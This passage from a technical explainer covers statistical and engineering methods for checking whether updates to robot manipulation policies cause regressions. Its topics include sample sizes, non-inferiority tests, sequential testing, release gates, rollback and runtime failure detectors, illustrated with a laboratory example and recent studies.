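The engineers tested 20 tasks, though, and each test is another chance for a fluke. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value is 0.04, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test of the heating-plate button gives the same result, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the update destroyed two skills, even though the overall comparison is inconclusive.

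Ten pairs per task are only just enough to detect the complete loss of a skill. If the new version had poured successfully once, the fall from ten successes to one would have given a corrected *p* of about 0.08 and missed the significance threshold. With five pairs per task, even a fall from five successes to none would give a *p* of 0.06 before any correction.

### When a test finds no difference

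In a release report, "no significant difference" may mean that the two versions are equally good or that the test was too small. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared two policies for a robot that had to put a toy carrot on a plate. One policy succeeded in 68% of 100 attempts and the other in 76%, but none of the statistical tests they tried found a significant difference. They warn that this doesn't mean the policies are equal. If the true success rates matched the observed ones, a test would have to allow up to about 500 attempts per policy to distinguish them reliably.

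Engineers can calculate roughly how many trials they need before they start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% level, each version needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. With a small refinement, this gives about 200 trials per version for a fall from 90% to 80%, and about 435 for a fall from 95% to 90%.

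The formula assumes that the two versions are tested in separate trials. Pairing the trials, so that both versions face the same arrangements, can greatly reduce the number needed if the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. It doesn't reduce the number if their outcomes are unrelated. For example, if an update turns success into failure in a tenth of cases and never does the reverse, about 80 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

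Most robot tests are far smaller than this. On the Toyota study's project page, Barreiros and colleagues calculate that a success rate measured over 50 attempts usually has a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They suggest that many robotics papers "may be measuring statistical noise".

### Showing that a loss is small

Non-inferiority testing, which is common in drug trials, checks whether a new version is unacceptably worse than the old one. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance. The test then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, rather than that the two perform equally, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject this assumption. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the change in performance must lie above the negative of the margin. With a margin of five points, an interval from −3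 to +4 passes and one from −12 to +10 fails.

In an ordinary test, running fewer trials makes a loss of performance harder to detect, which rewards testing too little. A non-inferiority test removes that reward because fewer trials make approval harder to get.

The table shows roughly how many separate trials are needed for an 80% chance of a clear answer. The last two rows use a one-sided 5% test because only a loss of performance matters.

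| Aim | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 90% to 80% | 200 |
| Detect a fall from 95% to 90% | 435 |
| Show that any loss is below 10 points, if both versions succeed 90% of the time | 110 |
| Show that any loss is below 5 points, if both versions succeed 90% of the time | 445 |

Testing all 20 of the laboratory's old tasks with a five-point margin would take 17,800 attempts. At two minutes each, that is nearly 600 hours of robot time.

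Pooling the tasks takes much less testing but can hide a failure on one of them. The interval for the laboratory's overall result starts at about −3, so the update would pass with a margin of five points even though the robot can no longer pour. Separate tests would catch this, but they would also block many harmless updates. If nothing had changed and each task had an independent 80% chance of passing, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time. One compromise is to set narrow margins for tasks where failure would have serious consequences and wider ones elsewhere. The engineers should choose the margins before they see the results, so that they can't pick margins that let the update through.

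The Toyota study shows how a good average can hide poor performance on one task. Its large model, pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned for each one, did better overall than policies trained from scratch. But in a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, substantially less often than before fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position.

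Barreiros and colleagues did not see the robot freeze this way when they changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, so a test only under these supposedly harder conditions would have missed the fault. They did not correct their significance tests for the number of tasks, so a few of the smaller differences between policies on single tasks may be due to chance, but the 89 motionless attempts are too many to explain that way.

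### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Since trials are expensive, engineers may want to run 20, look at the result and run ten more if it is unclear. Each extra look makes it more likely that a "significant" difference will appear by chance. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues showed in simulated comparisons that repeating an ordinary test after every trial raises the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

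Their alternative, STEP, lets engineers check the result after every trial. The engineers first set a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false alarms. The software spreads that rate evenly over the possible trials and calculates in advance which scores justify stopping. If the trials reach the maximum without a decision, the comparison is inconclusive.

One of the STEP experiments compared an early and a later version of a towel-folding policy from the same training run. Over 50 attempts each, the early version succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 attempts per version, depending on the maximum number of attempts allowed. It did not reduce the number of attempts in the carrot comparison, where the success rates differed by only eight percentage points. Sequential testing can detect large regressions in few attempts, but small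 ones still need hundreds.

STEP records only success or failure. Its successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit, as Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Success*. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{\text{next}} = X\left[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The scores *r* run from 0 to 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the next pair counts, and the software must set it before that pair's result is known. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the new version passes as better when *X* reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If ξ stayed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new version succeeded would multiply *X* by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row would be enough. Swapping the two scores in the formula gives a test for a loss of performance.

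Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied N-SCORE to five of Toyota's real tasks, for which the original study had made 500 attempts. N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 286 attempts, compared with 376 for STEP with success alone. On an apple-cutting task, success rates could not distinguish the policies after 50 attempts each, but partial credit did so after 29. No method could distinguish the policies on a task that involved installing a bicycle brake rotor. Engineers would still need to count completed tasks separately, since partial credit can hide a fall in that number.

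Both methods were designed to show that one policy is better than another. N-SCORE's formula should also work for testing non-inferiority if the engineers add their margin to the difference between the scores. A pair with equal scores would then add a little evidence that any loss is within that margin, and a pair in which only the new version fails would remove a lot.

### Comparisons across many sites

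A developer may also want to know whether a new version does better outside the developer's own laboratory. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and scenes. In each comparison, an evaluator ran two unidentified policies one after the other from nearly the same starting conditions, scored their progress and chose the better one. The project collected 612 comparisons of seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm.

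To check the ranking from paired comparisons, the team ran all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. That ranking agreed with this fuller test better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Even when two policies earned the same progress score, evaluators often preferred one, for example because it moved faster. Paired comparisons could therefore reveal a slowdown that doesn't change the success rate.

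Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to four types of robot in *RoboColosseum*, a larger project with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. They compared five VLAs and three general AI agents, and fine-tuned the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. Rankings differed widely between types of robot, with an agreement of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks also differed between robots, which probably explains part of this.

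Base models' rankings before fine-tuning were also a poor predictor of their rankings afterward. An owner who switches to a newer base model because it leads a public ranking could therefore end up with a worse robot. The owner would have to compare the fine-tuned versions on the robot that will use them.

Even an accurate ranking gives little information about small losses. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and an update lowers the first to 84%. It still ranks first. A direct comparison of the old and new versions can also mislead if it covers many tasks. In our laboratory's table, the new version wins 28 of the 48 pairs with different outcomes, so it would probably rank above the old version despite the two lost skills. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their open-ended design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and recommend smaller, targeted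 tests alongside it.

### Predicting success without running the robot

Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials of each version. Barreiros and colleagues ran each simulated task 200 times per policy, four times as often as each real one. But success rates on two tasks were higher on the real robot than in the simulator. For one, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. The team could not explain the difference on the other, which involved placing a kiwi fruit. If a simulator underestimates both versions equally, the measured difference between them may still be accurate. But if its time limit is too short, an update that slows the robot could look much worse in the simulator than on the real robot, because more attempts would run out of time.

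The study also shows why engineers fall back on simulation. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had applied the wrong normalisation values to some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real experiments would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in simulation. It made little difference under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better when conditions changed.

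A learned world model could replace a hand-built simulator. It predicts what the cameras will show after each movement, so a policy can attempt a task inside the predictions. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues consider both approaches promising but say the gap between simulation and reality makes rigorous comparison difficult. They cite methods that estimate how well a single policy works by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones, but these methods do not yet compare two policies. A world model trained on recordings of our laboratory's old gripper would also have little basis for predicting how the longer fingers grip a tube.

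Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edit photographs instead of simulating movement. Their software takes images from the start of ordinary attempts and changes one thing, such as the lighting or the table's background. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request. The software then measures how far each edited image lies from familiar ones in the policy's own internal representation. It predicts the success rate as

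$$\text{predicted success} = 1 - \text{share of images flagged as unfamiliar}$$

The team sets the threshold for "unfamiliar" so that this formula gives the policy's known success rate under normal conditions.

In over 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The predictions were accurate enough to find serious weaknesses. For example, the method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would matter more than having a person stand nearby. A change of a few centimetres in height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. Further training with data from the three conditions predicted to be worst raised success rates in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

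Errors of this size are too large for approving an update that may have lost five points. The errors for the old and new versions could also have opposite signs, which would make the predicted difference even less accurate. The method needs a measured success rate for each version, so it cannot replace the basic trials. It also uses only images from the start of an attempt, so it would miss a new tendency to squeeze a tube too hard halfway through.

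### Tests that grow with each new device

Each new instrument also needs new tests, which take time to write. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates test writing for planners that control devices through software commands. A language model takes a description of a device and writes a specification of its settings, functions and effects on its surroundings. It then writes a working simulation and checks for that simulation. The software then generates requests and runs a reference solution for each to confirm that the expected result is correct.

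The resulting benchmark, SynthDCB, simulates 114 types of device in homes, cars and phones. It has 2,560 test tasks, and the best of 22 models completed 88.8% of them. Building the three settings took a couple of hours and an estimated $120 of model use, before discounts. The team estimates that people would need over a month to do the same work.

The test suite can still miss much of what a device does. Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared a generated simulation of a robot vacuum with a real device's protocol. Even with the most detailed input, the simulation fully covered 22 of 23 properties but only 19 of 29 functions and 30 of 39 event requirements. A planner could misuse one of the other ten functions and still pass every test. Engineers who generate tests this way should therefore compare them with the device's manual and list the functions the tests leave out.

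They should also keep the old test cases unchanged and score them separately, so that high scores on easy new tasks cannot hide a loss of performance on the old ones. For our laboratory, a simulated centrifuge could test whether the planner sends the right commands, but the arm would still need trials with the real lid and tubes.

The centrifuge task has no earlier success rate to compare with, so the engineers have to set an absolute standard. Suppose the robot loads the centrifuge 20 times without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is

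$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

so it could still fail about one time in seven. To bring that bound below 1%, the robot would need 299 successful loads in a row.

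## Which tests must be rerun, and what do release gates and rollback catch?

Thoroughly retesting the laboratory's 20 old tasks would take thousands of attempts, so the engineers will want to know which tests they can skip. Software developers have faced the same problem for decades, but their usual solution relies on a readable list of changes, and retraining a model does not produce one.

### Choosing tests from a list of changes

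In ordinary software, regression test selection finds the tests whose results a change could affect. Suppose one file of a program calculates prices and another prints labels. If a developer edits only the label file, a tool can select the tests that use that file and skip the rest. A selection method is called safe if it never skips a test that could reveal a fault in the change. Developers can guarantee this for ordinary code by tracing which parts of the program depend on which.

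Two versions of a fine-tuned policy can share the same training code and differ only in their weights, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a skill such as pouring or pressing a button. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, applied a file-based selection method to 48 simulated updates of learned robot skills. The method selected no tests when it compared source files, because none had changed, and every test when it compared weight files, because they changed in every update.

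Comparing files is still useful if a robot keeps a separate adapter for each device. Retraining the centrifuge adapter cannot change how the robot presses the heating-plate button if that task uses a different adapter and everything else stays the same. But our laboratory has also replaced the gripper, which all 20 old tasks use, so an accurate list of dependencies would select all of them for retesting.

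### When one module decides the result

In the main task of the module-swap study, two simulated robot arms insert a peg into a hole. Four modules, labelled reach, grasp, lift and place, take control in turn. The team trained four versions of each module from different random starting values to represent successive updates. They tested each of the 16 versions alone for 100 attempts, then swapped versions in and out of the four-module system, using the same 100 starting arrangements each time.

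One reach module succeeded alone in 88.0% of attempts. None of the other 15 modules exceeded 32.0%, and nine of them scored 5% or less. Putting the strong module into the other three systems transformed their results:

| System | With its own reach module | With the strong reach module |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 68% |
| B | 19% | 74% |
| C | 31% | 77% |

Taking the strong module out of its own system cut success from 71% to between 12% and 40%. When other modules also changed, including it raised average success by up to 52 percentage points. But gains and losses across all the reach swaps cancelled out almost exactly, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the choice of reach module made no difference.

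Qin and colleagues found a similar effect when a simulated arm opened a door, with 30 attempts per combination. Swapping in a good grasp module raised one system's success rate from zero to 83.3%. Swapping in a place module that succeeded 80% of the time alone left the same system at zero, apparently because the attempt had already failed by the time that module took control. Swaps would make no difference in a simple picking task, where every module always succeeded. Four other tasks allowed no comparison because every module scored zero alone.

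One way to reduce testing would be to compare the movements that different versions choose and retest the version that differs most. This failed on the peg task because the strong module ranked third of the four reach modules by average distance from the others, while the most unusual one succeeded alone in 3% of attempts. A large difference in movements shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the robot has got better or worse. Fine-tuned versions would probably differ less than these separately trained ones, so the method still needs to be tested on ordinary updates.

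### Half the tests, and apparently a better score

Qin and colleagues propose that engineers first test the old and new modules alone. If the success rates differ by at least ten points, engineers use that result to decide whether to accept the update. Otherwise, they run the whole task. In both cases, they tolerate a loss of up to five points.

To score this rule, the team needed a reference label for each of the 48 updates. They labelled an update good only if whole-task success rose over the 100 paired attempts, and counted every other update as a regression, including one exact tie:

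| Rule | Agreement with the label | Regressions caught | Whole-task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 50.0% | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| Test modules alone | 75.0% | 13 of 24 | 0 |
| Mixed rule | 81.25% | 15 of 24 | 24 |
| Full retesting | 75.0% | 12 of 24 | 48 |

Full retesting scored lower than a rule that runs half as many tests because it accepts small losses that are labeled regressions, such as a fall in success from 70% to 67%. Twelve updates had such losses, and full retesting was therefore scored as wrong on all of them. The mixed rule rejected three of the twelve because of their modules' results alone.

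The mixed rule's advantage therefore comes from three small losses, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance. With 30 attempts per test instead of 100, full retesting did better, agreeing with the label 85.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the mixed rule. Each attempt was then worth 3.3 points, so fewer losses fell between zero and five points.

All nine regressions that the mixed rule missed were smaller than five points. Testing modules alone missed three larger ones, which the extra whole-task tests caught. For this task, the rule halved the number of whole-task tests without missing a large loss. It saved less robot time, because testing the 16 modules individually took 1,600 attempts. Including those, the total falls from 4,800 attempts to 4,000, although engineers can reuse the single-module results when they test later combinations.

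A single VLA has no separate modules to test, but our engineers could test its picking, pouring and pressing skills separately. They could run the long procedures only when the skill tests give no clear answer.

### What a gate caught, and what it rejected

In their life-cycle study, Qin and colleagues measured a release gate on the same peg task. They ran four series of updates, each with its own random seed and 13 rounds of training. In three rounds of each series, they replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its weights. This gave 12 planted regressions for each of three release rules:

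| Release rule | Planted regressions | Average fall in reward when one arrived | False rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Stopped 12 of 12 | None | Not applicable |
| No gate | Released all 12 | 14.5% | Not applicable |
| Release, then roll back | Released all 12, reversed 9 | 17.6% | 0 |

The gate ran the old and new versions for 30 attempts each and accepted the new one if its average reward, a running score for progress, was no more than 10% lower. The team used reward instead of success rate because completed insertions were so rare that the success rate could be zero both before and after a regression.

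Stopping all 12 was close to guaranteed, because the team had made the noise strong enough to cause losses well over 10%, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%. The result does not show whether a gate would catch smaller losses. It also does not show whether a gate would catch the loss of a few old skills, because random noise damages a whole module.

The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the updates that the team had not damaged. The rate was 0% in two series and 40% and 50% in the other two. These rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can make a policy worse, but nobody checked which of the rejected versions were sound. Still, a gate like this is likely to delay some useful updates.

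### What rollback missed

Under the rollback rule, every version was released, and the previous one was restored if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The rule missed three regressions, all in one series, because they reduced reward by only 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% against that median. When the team later tried weaker noise, the rule again missed every loss below the threshold. It raised no false alarms in 12 tests of undamaged versions.

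A threshold like this can miss a large loss that builds up over several releases. Suppose each release lowers reward by 7%. The newest version is then about 13.5% below the median of the last three, so the detector is never triggered. A gate that allows a 10% loss from the previous version also passes every release. After five releases, the robot has lost 30% of its original reward. To catch this, engineers can compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one.

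Rollback was also slightly incomplete. Each module stores a record of its best reward, which is used to judge later training. The software restored the old weights but not this record, so a restored module could still be compared with a version that was no longer there.

### The same recipe, a different robot

Qin and colleagues trained one method three times, changing only the random seed. The best success rates in the three runs were 73.3%, 23.3% and 70.0%. If our engineers fine-tune the policy again from the same data, perhaps because they have lost the original file, the robot could behave noticeably differently and would need new tests.

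The team also found that its documentation wrongly described the four modules as specialists, each trained for one phase of the task. The code had trained every module on the whole task, and a clock passed control from one to the next. The module-swap study uses the same phase labels and simulation framework, so its modules may have been whole-task policies too. That would explain how a "reach" module could insert a peg by itself.

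With the same amount of training, a single policy reached an average best success rate of 95.0%, compared with 3.3% for the four that took turns. The clock often switched control to another module after the peg had been inserted, and that module pulled the peg out of position before the attempt ended. Letting the successful module keep control raised the success rate from 3.3% to 26.7%. Testing each module alone would not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when control switched between modules.

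### A safety layer that passed its test by stopping the robot

A gate should also test the safety layer, but the life-cycle study shows how such a test can mislead. The study's safety layer cut safety violations by 98% to 100% on five single-arm tasks, mainly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros. Across all six tasks, it discarded 75% to 100% of the commands.

The cause was a forbidden zone in the wrong place. The configured zone was a 10 cm square, but the software added an 8 cm margin on every side, making it 26 cm across, and it lay in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. On the two-armed peg task, the layer monitored only one arm and cut violations by just 34.9%.

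The discarded commands are much better evidence that the layer was stopping the robot than the fact that no task succeeded with it switched on. On five of the six tasks, success was already zero without the layer, partly because untrained policies were controlling the robot in four of them. On the sixth, success fell from 2% to zero, a difference of one attempt in 50.

The original test recorded violations and blocked commands but not whether the robot finished its task, so a motionless robot would have received a perfect score. Qin and colleagues suggest checking that the configured limits allow a movement known to be good. After every gripper change, our laboratory could replay a safe tube transfer through the layer, then try a movement the layer should block.

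### A trial period with the old policy standing by

Simulated and supervised tests cannot include everything a robot encounters at work. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each new policy while the robot kept working. Their system, Robo-COP, uses a language-model planner to write short programs that call either scripted movements or a version of π0.5. It saves the successful parts of its attempts, even if the task as a whole failed, and fine-tunes π0.5 on them.

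The new policy then gets a trial of up to 25 attempts. The planner tries it first on the skills it was meant to improve, and falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement if it fails. Since a fallback can hide such a failure, the system also checks individual skills. To replace the old policy, the new one has to satisfy

$$S_{\text{trial}} \ge S_{\text{old}} - 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{new}}(s) \ge r_{\text{old}}(s) - 0.10$$

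where *S* is the success rate on the whole task and *r(s)* is the share of calls to skill *s* that finish. The second check covers admitted skills, which are those that earlier accepted updates were meant to improve. A language model also reviews whether the new policy performed its target skills properly. If fewer than five attempts used the new policy, the system discards it as untested.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on ten simulated tasks and rejected five of the 12 new policies. The final systems succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on 50 new arrangements per task. The same planner with an unchanging policy succeeded in 64.8%, and a version that fine-tuned on a fixed schedule and released every new policy succeeded in 65.8%.

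The average overstates how reliable the trial period was. On three of the six tasks where the system accepted an update, it ended up performing worse than the fixed-policy version. On one of these, taking bananas out of a bin, its success rate was 72%, compared with 90% for the fixed-policy version. More than half of the overall gain came from a block-sorting task on which the fixed-policy version fell to 6%. The two versions had also collected different notes in memory, so the policy updates may not explain all of these differences.

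With only 25 attempts, the whole-task check can also give the wrong result. Suppose the old system's success rate is exactly 80%, so the new one needs at least 18 successes to pass. A version whose true rate is 60% would pass about 15% of the time, and one as good as the old system would fail about 11% of the time.

The check on admitted skills is weaker still. It ignores any skill with fewer than five calls, and it can count a call as finished when the arm has only stopped moving. No skills have been admitted at the first update, so nothing directly protects what the original policy could do. In our laboratory, all 20 old tasks would have to be on the list of admitted skills from the start.

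On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues tried three tasks with 20 final tests each. The system accepted an update for one task and then succeeded 14 times, compared with seven for the unchanging system. That result is encouraging, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The system rejected an update for another task, where both systems scored 40%. It never triggered training for the third task. When the team forced an update for that task and released it without checks, success was 20% instead of 40%, or four fewer successes.

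The system also revises the planner's notes after each trial. If the old policy kept dropping a red block, a note may recommend a scripted grasp, and the planner would then never try the new policy on that block, even though the new policy can grasp it. A rejected policy can also leave misleading notes, because the planner may have recorded that policy's failures as reasons to avoid the restored one. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified after accepting or rejecting a policy.

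### Hidden regressions in readable code

Engineers can read exactly what changed in a code update, but they can still miss a regression. *MARGIN* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots controlled by programs that a language model had written. The model revised programs that already succeeded in all 15 development scenes, aiming to make them finish in fewer steps. The team accepted a revision if it still succeeded in all 15 and left more time to spare in the slowest scene.

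In the second round, they tested 74 accepted revisions on 50 new scenes each. They then worked out how the results would have changed if they had applied a further check before accepting each revision. In the table, a regression is a negative flip and a recovery is a positive flip:

| Further check | Extra episodes | Regressions | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.68% | 0.89% |
| A vision-language model reviews suspicious revisions | 0 | 0.59% | 0.78% |
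| Run both programs for randomly chosen revisions | 1,040 | 0.59% | 0.86% |
| Run both programs for suspicious revisions | 1,040 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Run both programs for every revision | 2,960 | 0.43% | 0.81% |

Running the old and revised programs in the same 20 scenes for every revision exposed regressions that the development tests had missed, but the benefit was small. In 3,700 final episodes, it prevented about nine regressions and gave up about three recoveries, and it required 2,960 extra episodes. Choosing which revisions to check by warning signs, such as a change in the height at which the gripper released an object, worked little better than choosing them at random. Review by a vision-language model left as many regressions as the random check did.

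Two of the team's other results could help our engineers use their testing time better. Programs that had less than a quarter of their time left in the slowest development scene later failed in 4.00% of new scenes, compared with 1.35% for the rest. Tasks that the robot only just completes therefore deserve extra attempts. Duan and colleagues also stopped testing a candidate as soon as it could no longer win. With *k* successes after *n* of *N* attempts, the best possible final score is

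$$k + (N-n)$$

If a candidate program would miss the required score even by succeeding at every remaining attempt, those attempts cannot change the decision. On one recorded sequence of candidates, skipping such attempts cut the number of episodes by 53.5% without changing which programs were selected.

### A release procedure for the laboratory robot

Our engineers start by giving the whole release one version number, which covers the training data, the policy and planner weights, the movement ranges, the prompts, notes and device files, the drivers, the calibration, the safety limits and the model of gripper. They keep a copy of everything, including the exact weights they tested, because retraining may not reproduce them.

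Before any trials, the team compares the new configuration with the old one to find unintended changes. They then run known safe and unsafe movements through the safety layer at low speed, with no samples on the bench. These checks take minutes and could prevent a day of testing with the wrong range file.

At the release gate, both versions attempt all 20 old tasks with the long-fingered gripper. The engineers set a separate limit for each task in advance. Suppose the new version needs at least eight successes in ten attempts to pass on pouring. It fails the first three, so it can no longer reach eight and the engineers can stop the test. The gate blocks the release even though the overall score would have risen from 80% to 84%.

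If the policy uses separate adapters, the engineers could keep the old one for pouring and pressing the button, and use the new one for everything else. In the earlier paired trials, that combination would have succeeded in 188 of 200 attempts. But the engineers would have chosen it after seeing those results, so it needs a fresh test that includes the software that switches between adapters.

A version that passes goes into limited release. Qin and colleagues describe how developers of ordinary software often send a new version to a small share of users first. The laboratory could begin with tubes of water, with a technician beside the emergency stop and the old version available for the old tasks. It would record which version finished each task. The robot should not switch policies automatically while its fingers are inside the centrifuge, because the old policy has never operated there.

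Limited release reduces the harm a fault can do, but it may not reveal a rare fault. If the robot breaks a tube an average of once in 100 runs, there is about a 60% chance that 50 supervised runs will include no breakages.

The engineers also need to decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who can order it. One collision with the rotor might be enough, while a few extra dropped caps might justify only more tests. The engineers should also practise the rollback. If a supplier runs the policy on its own computers, the laboratory has to confirm that the old version will remain available.

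### Going back after the hardware has changed

Restoring an old version of ordinary software usually restores its old behaviour. Qin and colleagues point out that a restored robot skill may not work as it used to, because its performance depends on surroundings that may have changed since it was trained. The robot's hardware may also have changed. Our laboratory can reload version 3 in a few minutes, but its test results come from a robot with short fingers and may not hold for different ones.

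Restoring every old file could even be dangerous, because the old safety limits do not allow for the longer fingers. The engineers have to separate the settings that belong to the model from those that belong to the hardware:

| Part of the release | What to do if the long fingers stay on |
|---|---|
| Policy weights and movement range | Restore the old ones together |
| Planner weights and prompt | Restore the old ones, and block requests to use the centrifuge |
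| Finger length, camera calibration and safety limits | Keep the current values |
| Grip force | Keep the current setting, and test it with the old policy |
| Notes from earlier work | Mark advice about the withdrawn policy as unverified |

This combination of old weights and new hardware settings is a new version, and the engineers should test it before they release the update. They have already done part of this testing in the paired trials, where the old policy succeeded in 160 of 200 attempts with the long fingers, including all ten at pouring. Those results are a better guide to performance after a rollback than the original record is.

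If the old policy had failed badly with the long fingers, reloading it would not give the laboratory a working robot. The engineers would have to refit the short gripper, restore its settings, check the calibration and do without the centrifuge task. They should therefore keep the old gripper until the new version has proved reliable.

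## What can monitoring catch once the update is in service?

A runtime monitor that is good at stopping bad runs may not help anyone notice that bad runs have become more common. Suppose the laboratory's new version has passed its release gate and now loads the centrifuge twice a day. If a tube starts to slip, the monitor has seconds to detect the problem and stop the arm. Finding out whether the robot drops more tubes than it did before the update takes hundreds of runs and perhaps months.

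### Signs that an episode is failing

Most detectors calculate a failure score many times during an episode and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what they measure.

Some monitors read the policy's internal features, the lists of numbers a VLA calculates before it outputs a movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that learns from recorded successes and failures which features tend to accompany failure. The network adds less than a millisecond per step. *SAFE* tested it on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) for ranking failed episodes above successful ones was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on and 0.64 on tasks held back from training. Measuring how far the features lay from stored examples gave 0.60 on the held-back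 tasks, so the trained network had only a small advantage there.

Other detectors sample several movements from the policy for the same images and measure how much the movements differ. Drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. A related method, STAC, checks whether each new plan agrees with the previous one where they overlap. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that STAC took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples. Its alarms usually came after a successful attempt would have finished.

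A check for erratic movements can miss a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that reaches steadily for the wrong tube. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore combines such a check with a vision-language model that assesses whether the robot is making progress. It detects failures as they happen but does not predict them.

FAIL-Detect, a method from Xu and colleagues, looks for unusual observations. It learns only from successful runs, so nobody has to collect failures, and its score rises when the camera images and robot state look unlike those runs. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot,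 where they had 50 rollouts instead of 2,000. Both figures are optimistic because they use whichever scoring method did best in each case.

A failure detector can score well in simulation using only elapsed time, because many simulated failures run until the time limit. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) found that elapsed time alone caught every failure in one group of LIBERO tasks, with false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. Both that paper and *SAFE* cut recordings short to remove this advantage. In service, a monitor that had learned to rely on elapsed time would raise false alarms after any update that made the robot slower.

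The amount of warning these detectors give varies. *SAFE* reports that in one simulated test its detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step, perhaps because it recognised a difficult starting scene. In its real-robot examples, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped. An alarm after the tube has slipped may still prevent a collision, but it comes too late to save the tube. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that detectors warn late because they train on what happens after a mistake. They labelled the moment of failure in their recordings and trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what came before it. On unseen tasks, this improved a combined measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best of the trained alternatives.

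### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. If 2% of episodes fail, 1,000 episodes contain 20 failures and 980 successes. The monitor raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are right. The same monitor looks much better where failures are common:

| Episodes that fail | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
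|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Researchers usually test detectors in conditions like those in the first row, since they need plenty of failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with a rule that calls every episode a failure. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. On a real arm running π0, the rule scored 0.73 and the best detector 0.58. The rule's score implies that about 58% of the episodes failed. If 2% had failed, the rule would have scored 0.04.

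A monitor in service may also be less accurate than the one in the table. A balanced accuracy of 74% could mean that the monitor catches 74% of failures and raises false alarms in 26% of successes. If 2% of episodes fail, that gives about 15 true alarms and 255 false ones per 1,000 episodes. Technicians who have to check 18 alarms to find one failure will probably stop checking carefully.

Alarm counts are also a poor measure of whether the robot has got worse, because an update could raise either the failure rate or the false alarm rate. In the table, a rise in failures from 2% to 10% doubles the total from 67 alarms to 135. If failures stayed at 2% but the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 12%, the monitor would raise about 136 alarms.

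### What a calibrated threshold promises

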